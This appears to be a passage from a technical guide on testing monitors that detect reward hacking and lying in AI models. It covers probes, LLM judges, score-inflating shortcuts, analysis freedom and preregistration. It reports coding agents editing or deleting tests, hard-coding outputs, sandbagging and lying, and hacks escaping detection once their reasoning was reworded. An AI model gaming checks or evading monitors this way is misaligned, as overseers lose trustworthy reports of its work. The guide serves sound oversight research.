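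Judges that receive no special training avoid this kind of overfitting, but their accuracy also varies across datasets. Of the judges that Quan and colleagues ran on all six datasets, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other four, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. MALT and TRACE contain long transcripts of agents using tools, which are what a developer would most want to monitor. But they also differ from the other datasets in their mix of hacks and in how people labeled them, so length and tool use may not be the cause of the lower scores.

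### Lie detectors as an analogy

Researchers have done more tests of this kind on lies than on reward hacks. The two only partly overlap, since a model can end a test process early without asserting anything false, and it can lie when no reward is at stake. The lie-detection results are therefore evidence about how detectors in general perform when the type of misbehavior changes, but their exact figures should not be applied to reward hacking.

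Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, ran the closest equivalent to a test on new exploit families. They put open models in 12 settings meant to elicit lies, such as denying an ability, agreeing with a mistaken user or inventing a reason for an answer. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to detect half the types of lie and tested them on the other half. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data, but the detectors reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than a model that was only prompted with a question about lies. Training on more types of lie did not help.

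The detectors Hopkins and colleagues tested failed to generalize even though most of the training lies were on-policy, meaning that the monitored model produced them itself. A common explanation for such failures is that the training lies come from a different model, or from people, and so look different from the monitored model's own. This experiment suggests that on-policy data isn't enough to prevent them, though it may be necessary.

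Detectors rarely worked on types of misbehavior they were not trained on, and when they did, the two types looked alike. A detector trained on cases where a model denied that it could do a task with text characters also worked on cases where a model deliberately played chess badly. Both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on false factual statements did not work on lies told in a role-play. Surface similarity predicted the results better than the researchers' own categories did. Hopkins and colleagues point out that they did not test reward hacking, and many of their labels are debatable.

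A detector can also do worse than guessing. In a 2026 post on lie detection, the research group EleutherAI describes running five unmodified linear probes on a large set of deception datasets. Every probe did very well on some datasets but scored significantly below 0.5 on at least one other, where it usually gave lies a lower score than honest statements.

The arithmetic of a difference-of-means probe shows how this can happen. In the earlier example, the hacking average was (3, 1) and the honest average was (1, 1), so the probe used only the first number and compared it with a midpoint of 2. Suppose that in a new setting the hacks average (1, 4) and the honest cases average (3, 1). A typical hack then scores 1 − 2 = −1, and a typical honest case scores 3 − 2 = 1. The second number separates the classes well, but the probe doesn't use it, and the first number is now lower for hacks than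 for honest cases. Reversing the sign would fix the scores, but a developer would need labeled examples of the new misbehavior to know that.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is another analogous case. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that deception probes failed on one of two sandbagging models. The team looking for sandbagging also had no tasks on which it could be sure the models were performing honestly. The researchers later trained probes on text from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, but even that model's honest answers might look like underperformance. Someone who suspects a model of hacking may have the same trouble finding honest examples.

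### Where transfer went well

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had much better results in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, which could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes only on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, most of them written by people. The best type of probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development portions of these datasets. On the test portions, the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models fine-tuned or prompted for the same job, while using roughly a millionth of the compute.

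Several differences from the failures above may explain this. The most important is probably that you can usually tell the stakes of a conversation from its subject matter. A message about chest pain is high-stakes whether GPT-4o or a patient wrote it. But whether an answer is a reward hack depends on how it relates to the grader and the task, and whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes.

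GPT-4o's first training examples relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers generated more varied ones and used a simple word-count classifier to remove examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the answer. A probe trained on the remaining examples could not score well by recognizing a few words.

Some of the success comes from a test that was easier than deployment. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases from both. A deployed monitor would have to handle those cases. Even without them, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best language model caught 55%. Adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the target setting improved the probes significantly, so they had lost some performance from the change of setting.

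Some evidence on reward hacking is also positive. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find weaknesses in a reward model (a learned grader). A second model, the auditor, learned to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal representations. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, which may be because it learned from exploits that a model kept searching for rather than from a fixed list. But a reduction in hacking after training doesn't establish a high detection rate on a new family of hacks, and the auditor used the grader's activations, not those of the model that was hacking.

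The detectors from Ustaomeroglu and Qu and from Jiang and colleagues did well on hacks that resembled their training examples, but Jiang and colleagues' detector did much worse on the one family of hacks that did not.

A tester can use this pattern to write down the score they expect before the test. If the new hacks closely resemble the old ones, the detector would normally score almost as well on them. If they do not, an AUROC between about 0.65 and 0.85 would be typical. A score of 0.98 would be surprising and worth investigating, since the detector may have learned something general or the test data may contain a shortcut.

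### Shortcuts that inflate a score

The easiest shortcut to overlook is for a detector to rely on text meant to make the model hack. The hacks in *Terminal Wrench* came from agents whose prompt asked them to find a way around the task's checks. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) found in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that, in the original transcripts, a classifier that only counts words in an agent's first two actions can reach an AUROC of about 0.97.

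The dataset includes a cleaned version, in which a language model deleted the request and rewrote the agent's comments. Belenky and colleagues searched this version for remaining traces and flagged 1,246 of the 3,632 transcripts, or 34%. In some of these, the agent still described itself as an "authorized Red Team QA Agent". They dropped all the flagged transcripts before training their own detector.

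The best check for this shortcut is a set of transcripts from agents that received the same request and did not hack. When Belenky and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge such transcripts, its median suspicion score was 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.05 for agents that had never received the request. The judge seems to have reacted largely to the request itself. Belenky and colleagues consider that reasonable, and they left out the transcripts with the request but no hack when they compared the judge with their detector. A tester who wants to know whether a judge detects hacking should keep them in. Some may be failed attempts to hack, since the dataset's "non-hack" group includes runs that earned no reward, so a person should check a sample before counting every alarm as an error.

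Detectors can also take a shortcut by relying on the agent's written reasoning. Belenky and colleagues' detector uses a small network to turn a whole transcript into 128 numbers, then applies a linear probe to them. They tested it on tasks absent from its training data, so the results are evidence about new problems. Then they removed the agent's written comments and left only its tool calls and the terminal's output.

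| Text used in training | Text used in the test | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | everything | 0.947 | 83% |
| everything | actions and output only | 0.621 | 9% |
| actions and output only | actions and output only | 0.763 | 23% |

The second row shows that the detector relied heavily on the agent's comments. The third shows that the actions also contain some evidence, which a detector can learn to use if it has nothing else. The actions probably contain more evidence than this small network detected, because GPT-5.4 reached 0.92 on similarly stripped transcripts in *Terminal Wrench*. However, the honest transcripts in that test were easier to tell apart from hacks.

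A detector can legitimately use written reasoning if it will also have that reasoning in deployment. But another model, or the same model after more training, may reveal less of its reasoning. *Terminal Wrench* found that, with the commentary removed, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacks were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.88, and GPT-5.4's were the easiest. The wording of the reasoning also affects detection. When Belenky and colleagues had another model rewrite the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language, seven escaped detection.

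Quan and colleagues found that removing the reasoning lowered the AUROC of one judge, Qwen 3.5 Flash, from 0.977 to 0.950 but raised that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849. The extra text may have distracted the smaller model, or the agents' justifications may have misled it. A tester should therefore run the detector with and without the reasoning and report both scores.

Judges can also take a shortcut by guessing from the question. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, in which the model said it did not know. The reply was a lie only in the first group. The identical replies contained no evidence of lying, but three judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because they could tell which questions a language model could probably answer.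 Checking only whether a judge could answer the question itself gave an AUROC of 0.82.

A judge of reward hacking could likewise guess from the programming problem alone whether a response is a hack. Jiang and colleagues prevented this by comparing only responses to the same problem.

### Compare the detector with simpler methods

A high score on a new hack is less impressive if an ordinary check does just as well. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three such checks on coding agents. The agents received 154 difficult contest problems, each in a folder with a test script and a file of test cases that they could read and edit. The checks were hidden tests, which made up as much as 30% of each problem's test cases, a record of any changes to the test files, and language models that judged the final code.

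The hidden tests were only a rough guide to which solutions were hacks. Across three commercial coding agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were hacks, three were partial solutions that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other partial solutions passed both the visible and hidden tests. Some hard-coded solutions failed the visible tests, so a method that examined only successful submissions would have missed them.

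Checking for changed files caused a different kind of false alarm. Google's Gemini agent deleted the test script several times, but only after solving the problem correctly. It had apparently learned to clean up after itself.

The judges did best, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on problems with clear specifications. But the reported rates imply that the submissions used to compare the judges included only four hacks on such problems. Catching four out of four independent hacks supports a 95% lower confidence bound of only 47% on the detection rate. People also reviewed every flagged solution but only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that escaped every method would probably count as honest.

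The designers' knowledge also helped the judges, whose prompt listed the main ways to cheat in this environment, including reading the test file, hard-coding outputs and changing the tests. The only situation the prompt did not prepare them for was an incorrect test case in one problem, which Gabor and colleagues had not anticipated. Many of the judges missed the hacks on that problem, although it is debatable whether those solutions were hacks.

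Judges without such a list do worse. The TRACE benchmark of Deshpande and colleagues contains 517 transcripts of software work, 249 of them honest, and covers 54 categories of exploit. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts and software engineers checked them. The judges did not see the categories. When they examined one transcript at a time, the best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45%. This is a macro F1 score, which averages a judge's performance on the hacking and honest classes, not the share of hacks caught. A judge that called every transcript honest would score about 33%, so 45% is poor. Newer models may do better.

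GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when the judges could compare transcripts in groups, and this helped most when most of the transcripts in a group were honest. A test's result can therefore depend on which other transcripts are shown to the judge, so a tester should present transcripts the same way the deployed monitor will receive them.

TRACE also suggests which new families will be hardest to detect. When a judge did detect a hack, it usually identified the type if the exploit was mechanical, such as a changed test. It identified the type much less often for misuse of tools or leaked information, where the code can look normal and the problem lies in the context. Judges also tended to accept a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted it.

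Probes need the same comparison. Suppose a model learns to hack an arithmetic grader by copying a number from the prompt. A probe might detect this with an AUROC of 0.998, but a program that compares the answer with the prompt would catch every case and use almost no compute. In Jiang and colleagues' study, simple features of the final files did almost as well as a detector that also used activations. The advantage of using internal signals was also small in lie detection. EleutherAI's best text-only method averaged 0.926 on a competition's validation data, and adding signals from inside the monitored models raised this to 0.945.

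Judges sometimes detected Wong and colleagues' RL-emergent hacks better than probes built from outside data did. The judges received a general description of reward hacking and of the grader that didn't mention the loophole. In the coding environment, the best judge, Kimi K2.5, caught 87% of hacks with 4.7% false positives, while the probe at its usual threshold caught 51% with 9.6% false positives. The researchers chose the judges' prompt and thresholds using data from the environment, so the comparison favors the judges. In the other two environments, the judge and the probe were both weak, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.70.

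The most useful figures are how many hacks a detector catches that simpler methods miss and how many false alarms it adds. Belenky and colleagues measured these for their two detectors on 500 transcripts, 167 of them hacks. The detector that used all the text caught 143 hacks, and the one that used only actions caught 74. Only seven of those 74 were new, and they came with 43 more false alarms.

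## Limit and record the choices made after seeing the hacks

Developers make dozens of small decisions when they build and test a detector. The decisions they make after seeing the hacks can inflate its score, even if they build only one detector and report its results honestly.

### One honest analysis can still mislead

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) makes this argument about psychology, where researchers often judge a result by its p-value. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

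Gelman and Loken write y for the data, T for the statistical test and φ for the analyst's choices, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. They distinguish four procedures:

- **T(y):** Only one test is possible, and the researcher runs it.
- **T(y; φ):** Several tests are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
- **T(y; φ(y)):** The researcher runs one test but picks it in light of the data, and would have picked another if the data had looked different.
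- **T(y; φ_best(y)):** The researcher runs many tests and reports the best result.

A p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. If different random patterns would have led to different significant comparisons, false positives will occur more than 5% of the time, even though the researcher runs only one test on the actual data. Researchers criticized for this usually reply, correctly, that they did not run many tests and pick the best. But they wrongly assume that they fixed their choices in advance, when they based many of them on the data.

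One of their examples is a study that found that women near peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. The researchers had predicted something like this, but a result for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted their theory. They compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest. Each choice would have seemed natural to someone looking at only one dataset.

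Seeing the hacks can also influence how researchers design probes. Wong and colleagues first tried simple probes that averaged the activations over a response or used only the last token. The scores depended heavily on the length of the response, and the model's responses grew longer during training, so these probes soon missed hacks. They switched to a probe that learns which tokens matter most. This was good engineering, and they explained it openly. But they might have kept a simpler probe if the responses had stayed short, so their design depends partly on the hacks they saw.

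Gelman and Loken conclude that the evidence for such results is weaker than it looks, not that the results are false. They add that the problem is minor when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Flexible choices could easily explain an AUROC of 0.72 on 30 examples of a new exploit, but they are unlikely to explain the AUROC of 0.995 that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found across 904,000 tokens.

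### How quickly small freedoms add up

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations to measure the effect of such choices. They generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, starting with 20 observations per condition, and counted how often a researcher with some freedom of choice could find at least one significant result.

| What the researcher may choose | Share of samples with a false positive |
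|---|---|
| nothing | 5% |
| which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| whether to add 10 observations per condition if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| whether and how to control for gender | 11.7% |
| whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| all of the above | 60.7% |

To show that this works outside a simulation, they had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. Flexible analysis then produced the impossible result that the Beatles song had made its listeners almost a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates (p = 0.04).

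Developers have similar freedom when they test a detector. They can report either AUROC or the detection rate at a fixed threshold, collect more hacks after a disappointing result, or leave out an environment where something seemed to go wrong. These choices can raise a detector's score in the same way, although the percentages in the table do not apply because few detector tests depend on a p-value.

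### The choices in a detector

| Choice | Some reasonable options | How knowing the hacks could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs (matched examples of hacking and honest work) | written by people, written by a model, taken from real runs | designers make the examples resemble hacks they have read |
| Layer | any single layer, or an average of several | designers keep the layer that best separates the known hacks |
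| Token pooling (turning many token scores into one) | average, maximum, last token, learned weights | brief hacks favor the maximum, drawn-out ones the average |
| Label rule | attempts or successes, text patterns or a judge | designers write a rule that covers the exploits they know |
| Excluded trajectories | unfinished, ambiguous or very long responses | designers find good reasons to drop cases the detector gets wrong |
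| Threshold | a default such as 0.5, or a target false-positive rate | designers place it in the gap between known hacks and honest work |
| Metric | AUROC, accuracy, detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate | designers report the metric that looks best |
| Baseline | a text rule, a judge, a simpler probe | designers tune their own detector more carefully than its rival |

With just three options for each of these eight choices, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations.

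Some choices matter much more than others, and it is hard to know which in advance. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several designs for probes that grade answers. With 1,000 training questions, a probe on the last token had a macro F1 score of 0.834, while one that averaged over all tokens had 0.761. The last-token probe scored 0.767 with only 50 training questions, so the choice between these two designs mattered more than a twentyfold increase in data. The choice of layer made little difference, as long as it was a later one.

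Jiang and colleagues had to make a choice that their training data could not settle. One of their detectors adds up scores from several of the 88 candidate readouts, and they chose how many to use by cross-validation on the training problems. After they widened their labels to include more failed attempts, every number they tried scored about 0.999. They followed their rule and used all 88, which had beaten 44 by less than 0.0001. They reported the resulting AUROC of 0.974 on the test problems, although using 44 would have given 0.989. A team that had looked at the test scores first could easily have found a sensible reason to prefer 44.

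The choice of metric can change a conclusion completely. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using social media posts. A model can be almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least 10 shares, because very few do. When the task is to predict the number of shares from the same data, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. Accuracy also makes a hack detector look better than it is when hacks are rare. AUROC can mislead too if a tester pools data from several sources. Quan and colleagues point out that a detector can then gain credit for separating easy hacks in one dataset from easy honest cases in another, so they also report the average AUROC within each source.

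Comparisons with a baseline depend on which cases count as honest. Belenky and colleagues compared their detector with published figures for a language-model judge. The AUROCs were almost equal, but at a 5% false-positive rate their detector caught 21 percentage points more of the hacks. However, the two results come from different tests, because the detector's honest cases included agents that were asked to hack but did not, and the judge's excluded them. Belenky and colleagues disclose this in a footnote.

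### The best of 290 useless detectors

A team that tries 29 layers, five ways of pooling tokens and two label rules is testing 29 × 5 × 2 = 290 detectors. Searches of this size are common. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a search over layers, four pooling rules and three strengths of the penalty on large weights. For a model with 32 layers, that would be 32 × 4 × 3 = 384 versions.

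Now suppose that none of the 290 detectors can recognize hacking at all, so each has a true AUROC of 0.5. The measured values will still vary by chance. With n₁ hacks and n₀ honest cases, all independent, the standard error of a useless detector's AUROC is

SE = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀))

For 200 hacks and 200 honest cases, this is √(401 / 480,000) = 0.029. For 12 of each, it is √(25 / 1,728) = 0.120.

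The measured values roughly follow a bell curve around 0.5. The highest of 290 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.87 standard errors above the middle. The best useless detector should therefore score about

- 0.5 + 2.87 × 0.029 = 0.58 with 200 hacks and 200 honest cases
- 0.5 + 2.87 × 0.120 = 0.84 with 12 hacks and 12 honest cases

A score of 0.58 is unimpressive, but 0.84 is as good as many real detectors achieve on unfamiliar misbehavior. In the smaller test, any one useless detector has slightly more than a 0.5% chance of scoring at least 0.8, but the chance that at least one of the 290 will is roughly 80%.

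Tests of new exploit families are often effectively small, because 200 hacks from 12 families may provide little more information than 12 hacks. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes small sets of examples for finding biases that a model could exploit. Its documentation recommends at least 30 pairs of examples for each type of bias before making any claim about hacking. That is a sensible minimum for a single test, but it gives little protection when researchers pick the best of many detectors. With 30 hacks and 30 honest cases, the best of 290 useless detectors would still score about 0.72 on average.

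Real detectors are rarely independent. Detectors that read neighboring layers use similar information, so a lucky sample raises all their scores together without giving any one of them an advantage over the others. If every pair of detectors has correlation ρ, the expected inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if they were independent.

| Correlation between detectors | Best of 290, with 200 hacks and 200 honest cases | Best of 290, with 12 and 12 |
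|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The usual solution is to choose the detector on one set of data and measure it on another. A useless detector that reached 0.84 by luck would then average 0.5 on the second set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only training data to choose the layer for its probes, taking the earliest of 32 layers with the highest cross-validated AUROC. This choice cannot inflate the scores on the evaluation sets. The protection weakens each time developers change the detector after seeing an evaluation score, and the next section calculates by how much.

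### AI agents can search far more widely

Developers can now ask an AI agent to try hundreds of versions of an analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied what happens when the agent is given an opinion about the answer. They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. For each question, they wrote two short personas with opposing beliefs and gave each persona to 20 agents, for a total of 160 agents. They told all the agents to analyze the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, saw the results after every round, and chose one model to report at the end.

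The agents' conclusions tended to match their personas. On immigration, the average gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. The two groups' results were almost the same in the first round and diverged as the agents saw more of them. The agents' final choice of which model to report widened the gap.

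An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and most of the human experts passed 31 of the sample of 40 they judged (78%). Reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, not the other 99, so they could not tell how the agent had selected it. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 4,946 analyses across three datasets, four models and five personas. The personas ranged from one that considered the hypothesis implausible to one explicitly encouraged to search for supporting results. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the encouraged persona than with the skeptical one, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor passed 67% of all runs. Excluding the rest narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them.

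The two studies reached different results on whether a belief alone is enough to affect an agent's findings. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between agents that had read that the hypothesis was plausible and agents that had read the opposite. Miao and colleagues may have found a larger effect because they made every agent fit 100 models and choose among them, which gave a belief many more chances to affect the result. If so, a developer who asks an agent to keep improving a detector has reason to worry about the agent's beliefs even if the instructions sound neutral.

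Asking more agents to check the work may not help much. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test the same six hypotheses about stock trading. Written reviews by other agents hardly changed how much the results varied. The results became much more similar after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, mainly because the agents copied those reports. In trial runs without strict isolation, agents found and copied one another's files. An agent that builds detectors should therefore have no access to the test data or to anyone's notes about that data.

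### Keep a log of every variant

Developers can limit the damage by recording every version of the detector that they or their agents score. A useful entry gives the date, the settings, the version of the data, the result and the reason for keeping or dropping that version of the detector. The simplest way is to have the scoring program write an entry each time it runs, since people tend to forget versions they abandoned after a quick look.

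Written accounts of an analysis also leave out some decisions. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that compares the code of an analysis with its write-up to find "silent decisions", which appear only in the code. A fixed checklist would miss some of these too. About a third of 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses did not fit the categories they had prepared.

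If language models judge the hacks or agents run the analysis, the log should include their exact prompts and model versions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends also disclosing how many prompts the researchers tried in pilot tests. Trying 15 prompts is not misconduct, but readers need to know because the researchers may have kept the one that gave the result they expected.

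The log should also record which hacks each designer had read, and when. Someone who has read 50 transcripts may decide that hacks are usually brief and choose maximum pooling without testing an alternative, and a record of detector scores would not show that choice.

A reader with a complete log can count the variants and estimate how much selection could have inflated the best score. Simmons and colleagues also ask researchers who exclude observations to report the result with those observations included. Researchers testing detectors could do this by adding one row to a table.

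### Write the plan before the test

Preregistration means publishing or depositing a dated plan before collecting or analyzing the data. Hofman and colleagues adapted it for predictive models and split it into two parts. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome they want to predict, the data, the metrics and the baselines. Before testing, they record the finished model, any changes to the first part, and whether they have already seen the test data. Registration services can keep a dated plan private until its authors release it, which would suit a developer who does not want to reveal how a monitor works.

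Hofman and colleagues tried this with six PhD students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students needed reminders to commit to a single option. Afterward, the researchers asked what the students would do if the test result were worse than they expected. Half described going back to the test data, even though they had just completed a form designed to prevent this.

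A plan for testing a detector can fit on one page. This example uses 12 exploit families because, if they are sampled fairly, success on all 12 supports the claim that the detector works on at least 78% of families.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this model's coding environments, the monitor works on at least three-quarters of exploit families that its designers have not seen. |
| Test population | 12 families from people who did not work on the monitor, grouped by weakness before scoring. Each has 100 attempted hacks on different problems. There are also 2,000 honest responses to the same problems. |
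| Frozen artifact | The monitor's weights, layer, pooling rule and scoring code, with a digital fingerprint of the files and a date. |
| Threshold | 0.83, chosen on development data to give 1% false positives. Nobody may adjust it after seeing test scores. |
| Primary metric | The share of attempts that the monitor flags in each family. A family passes at 90% or more. |
| Exclusions | Only files that the scoring program cannot read. A second analysis counts unreadable hacks as misses and unreadable honest responses as false alarms. |
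| Stopping rule | Score everything once, after the last family is complete. Do not add or replace families after that. |
| Failure criterion | The claim fails if any family falls below 90%, or if the monitor flags more than 20 honest responses. |

The developers should commit in the plan to publishing the result whether the monitor passes or fails. They can still report AUROC and other results, as long as they label them exploratory.

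The stopping rule matters because repeated checking makes a false positive more likely. In another simulation, Simmons and colleagues began with 10 observations per condition and tested again after each new one, stopping at a significant result or at 50 observations. This produced false positives 22% of the time. A team that scores its monitor after each new family and stops when the record looks good is also more likely to get a good result by chance.

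A written failure criterion prevents the team from explaining away a bad result. Suppose the monitor catches 11 hack families and misses a twelfth, which exploits a timeout setting. The team could easily decide that timeouts are an infrastructure problem and report 11 out of 11, unless a written criterion required it to report that the original claim failed.

Designers can remove some choices instead of planning them. Wilhelm and colleagues average their monitor's token scores over a response and then across all the monitored layers, and raise an alarm at a fixed threshold of 0.5. They therefore do not need to choose a best layer or tune the threshold. However, averaging may make a brief hack harder to detect.

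### Run the choices that remain open

A plan will not settle every choice, and many published tests have no plan. For the remaining choices, researchers can use a *multiverse analysis*, which runs every reasonable combination of them and reports all the results. A *specification curve* plots those results from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one.

For a detector, this could work as follows:

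1. List the choices that remain open and the options for each.
2. Have someone who has not seen any results remove the options that are not defensible.
3. Run every remaining combination on the test data.
4. Report the share of combinations that support the claim, and which choices change the answer.

Suppose three layers, four pooling rules, two label rules and two exclusion rules remain, giving 48 combinations. If the detector meets the 90% mark in 46 of them, these choices hardly affect the result. If it meets the mark in only 12, all with maximum pooling, the claim depends on maximum pooling, and the developers should say so. They should not use the best of the 48 results as their headline, or count the results as independent, since all of them come from the same hacks.

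The second step stops bad options from diluting the results. Gao and Xiao had one agent list the possible choices in a published study and another reject invalid ones before anyone calculated an estimate. They applied this to ten published papers and produced 1,755 estimates, at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. In two of the papers, no valid specification supported the published conclusion. The choices that could most easily overturn a result were mostly ones the papers did not discuss. But the agents in their earlier experiment explored a narrower range of methods than human teams do, so people should also add options to the list.

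A multiverse can also show how unusual a reported result is. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, the probability that a randomly chosen defensible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They built a reference set of 4,392 analyses of the immigration data, which gave both positive and negative estimates. Of the analyses that human researchers had reported, 13.5% were in the most extreme 5% of this set. If only one of the other 47 detector combinations scored as high as the reported version, the one-sided m-value would be 2/48, or about 4%. Readers should then give more weight to the middle of the range, although this would not prove that anyone chose the reported version for its score. The m-value depends on how researchers build the reference set, so they need to describe that too.

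Checking a few variants is less convincing, because researchers can also choose which variants to check. Vaccaro tested 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models' estimates drift toward a number they have just seen. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Someone could have picked three models that all showed a positive effect and presented them as evidence that the finding was robust.

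### Objections to preregistration

In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz argues that researchers can game a plan before they register it. They often know which designs will produce the result they want, so they can register one of those and follow it exactly. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". For example, a drug company could register a trial that enrolls only the patients most likely to benefit. Similarly, developers could register a test of their detector on exploit families that closely resemble its training examples.

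This is a serious weakness, and a more detailed plan will not fix it. It helps if someone else chooses the families and if the claim describes them honestly, so that readers can see when a monitor has passed an easy test. Maziarz also worries that teams across a field will each register a different design and publish conflicting results. If ten companies each register a test that suits their own monitor, all ten could pass without anyone learning which monitor is best. To find out, they would need to run their monitors on the same test.

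Plans are also often incomplete or ignored. Maziarz cites one study in which the reports of about half of preregistered psychology experiments left out at least one planned hypothesis. In another, researchers running a clinical trial made some decisions without noticing that there were alternatives, so they could not have registered those decisions in advance. Maziarz still accepts that preregistration makes selective analysis harder and reduces the number of unpublished failures, although the evidence is mixed. For detectors, an automatic log would reveal some of the decisions missing from a plan.

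A plan for the final test does not need to restrict the exploration before it. Gelman and Loken share other researchers' worry that preregistration discourages exploration, and say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance. Wong and colleagues would have ended up with a worse probe if an early plan had forced them to keep averaging activations. Gelman and Loken suggest exploring freely first and then repeating the study with new data and a fixed plan. They describe a team that found a large effect and estimated a 99% chance that a second study would confirm it. The team ran the second study anyway and found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

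The main drawback of exploration for detectors is that it uses up new exploit families, which are scarce. If developers explore with four of their 12 families, a perfect record on the other eight supports a lower bound of 69%, compared with 78% for a perfect record on all 12. Exploration is usually still worthwhile if it leads to a much better monitor, but developers should decide how to divide the families before they look at any of them.

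The most important objection to a plan written after seeing the exploits is that it fixes the analysis but does not remove what the designers already know. Gelman and Loken similarly consider preregistration "close to meaningless" for election data that they and others have studied many times. Even if Ustaomeroglu and Qu had registered their alarm rule, their knowledge of the exploits would still have shaped their synthetic transcripts. A multiverse analysis would not help either, because every combination of analysis choices would use those transcripts. To find out how much that knowledge contributed to the score, they would need to freeze the monitor and test it on exploits they had never seen.

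## Work out how far a reused test set can mislead

Developers usually score a detector on the same test set more than once, changing the detector after they see each score. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set is no longer strictly a test set once a model's developers have learned something from it. The size of the resulting error depends on how many versions the developers score and, much more, on whether earlier scores influence later versions.

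### Detectors fixed in advance

Suppose developers fix k detectors before anyone collects the test set, then score all of them on the same n cases. A detector's measured accuracy is an average of n results, each 0 or 1. If the cases are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this average is likely to be from the detector's true accuracy:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

The union bound extends this to all k detectors. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so

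P(at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use this inequality as the starting point for their study of machine-learning competitions. To find the margin of error, set the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 test cases and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one detector, 6.4 for 100 detectors, 7.3 for 1,000 and 9.4 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of k. The bound doesn't require the detectors to be independent, so it also covers probes on neighboring layers.

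The same formula works for the detection rate, with n as the number of hacks. AUROC is an average over pairs of cases, so its margin comes from a related result, McDiarmid's inequality. With equal numbers of hacks and honest cases, the margin is twice as wide and grows with k in the same way.

### A majority vote of random guesses

The union bound fails if the developers use the scores to build another detector. For example, suppose a test set contains 500 hacks and 500 honest responses, and a developer has only detectors that guess at random. The developer then does the following:

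1. Score k random detectors on the test set.
2. Keep each detector that scored above 50%, and reverse the verdicts of each one that scored below 50%.
3. Build a final detector that takes a majority vote of all k.

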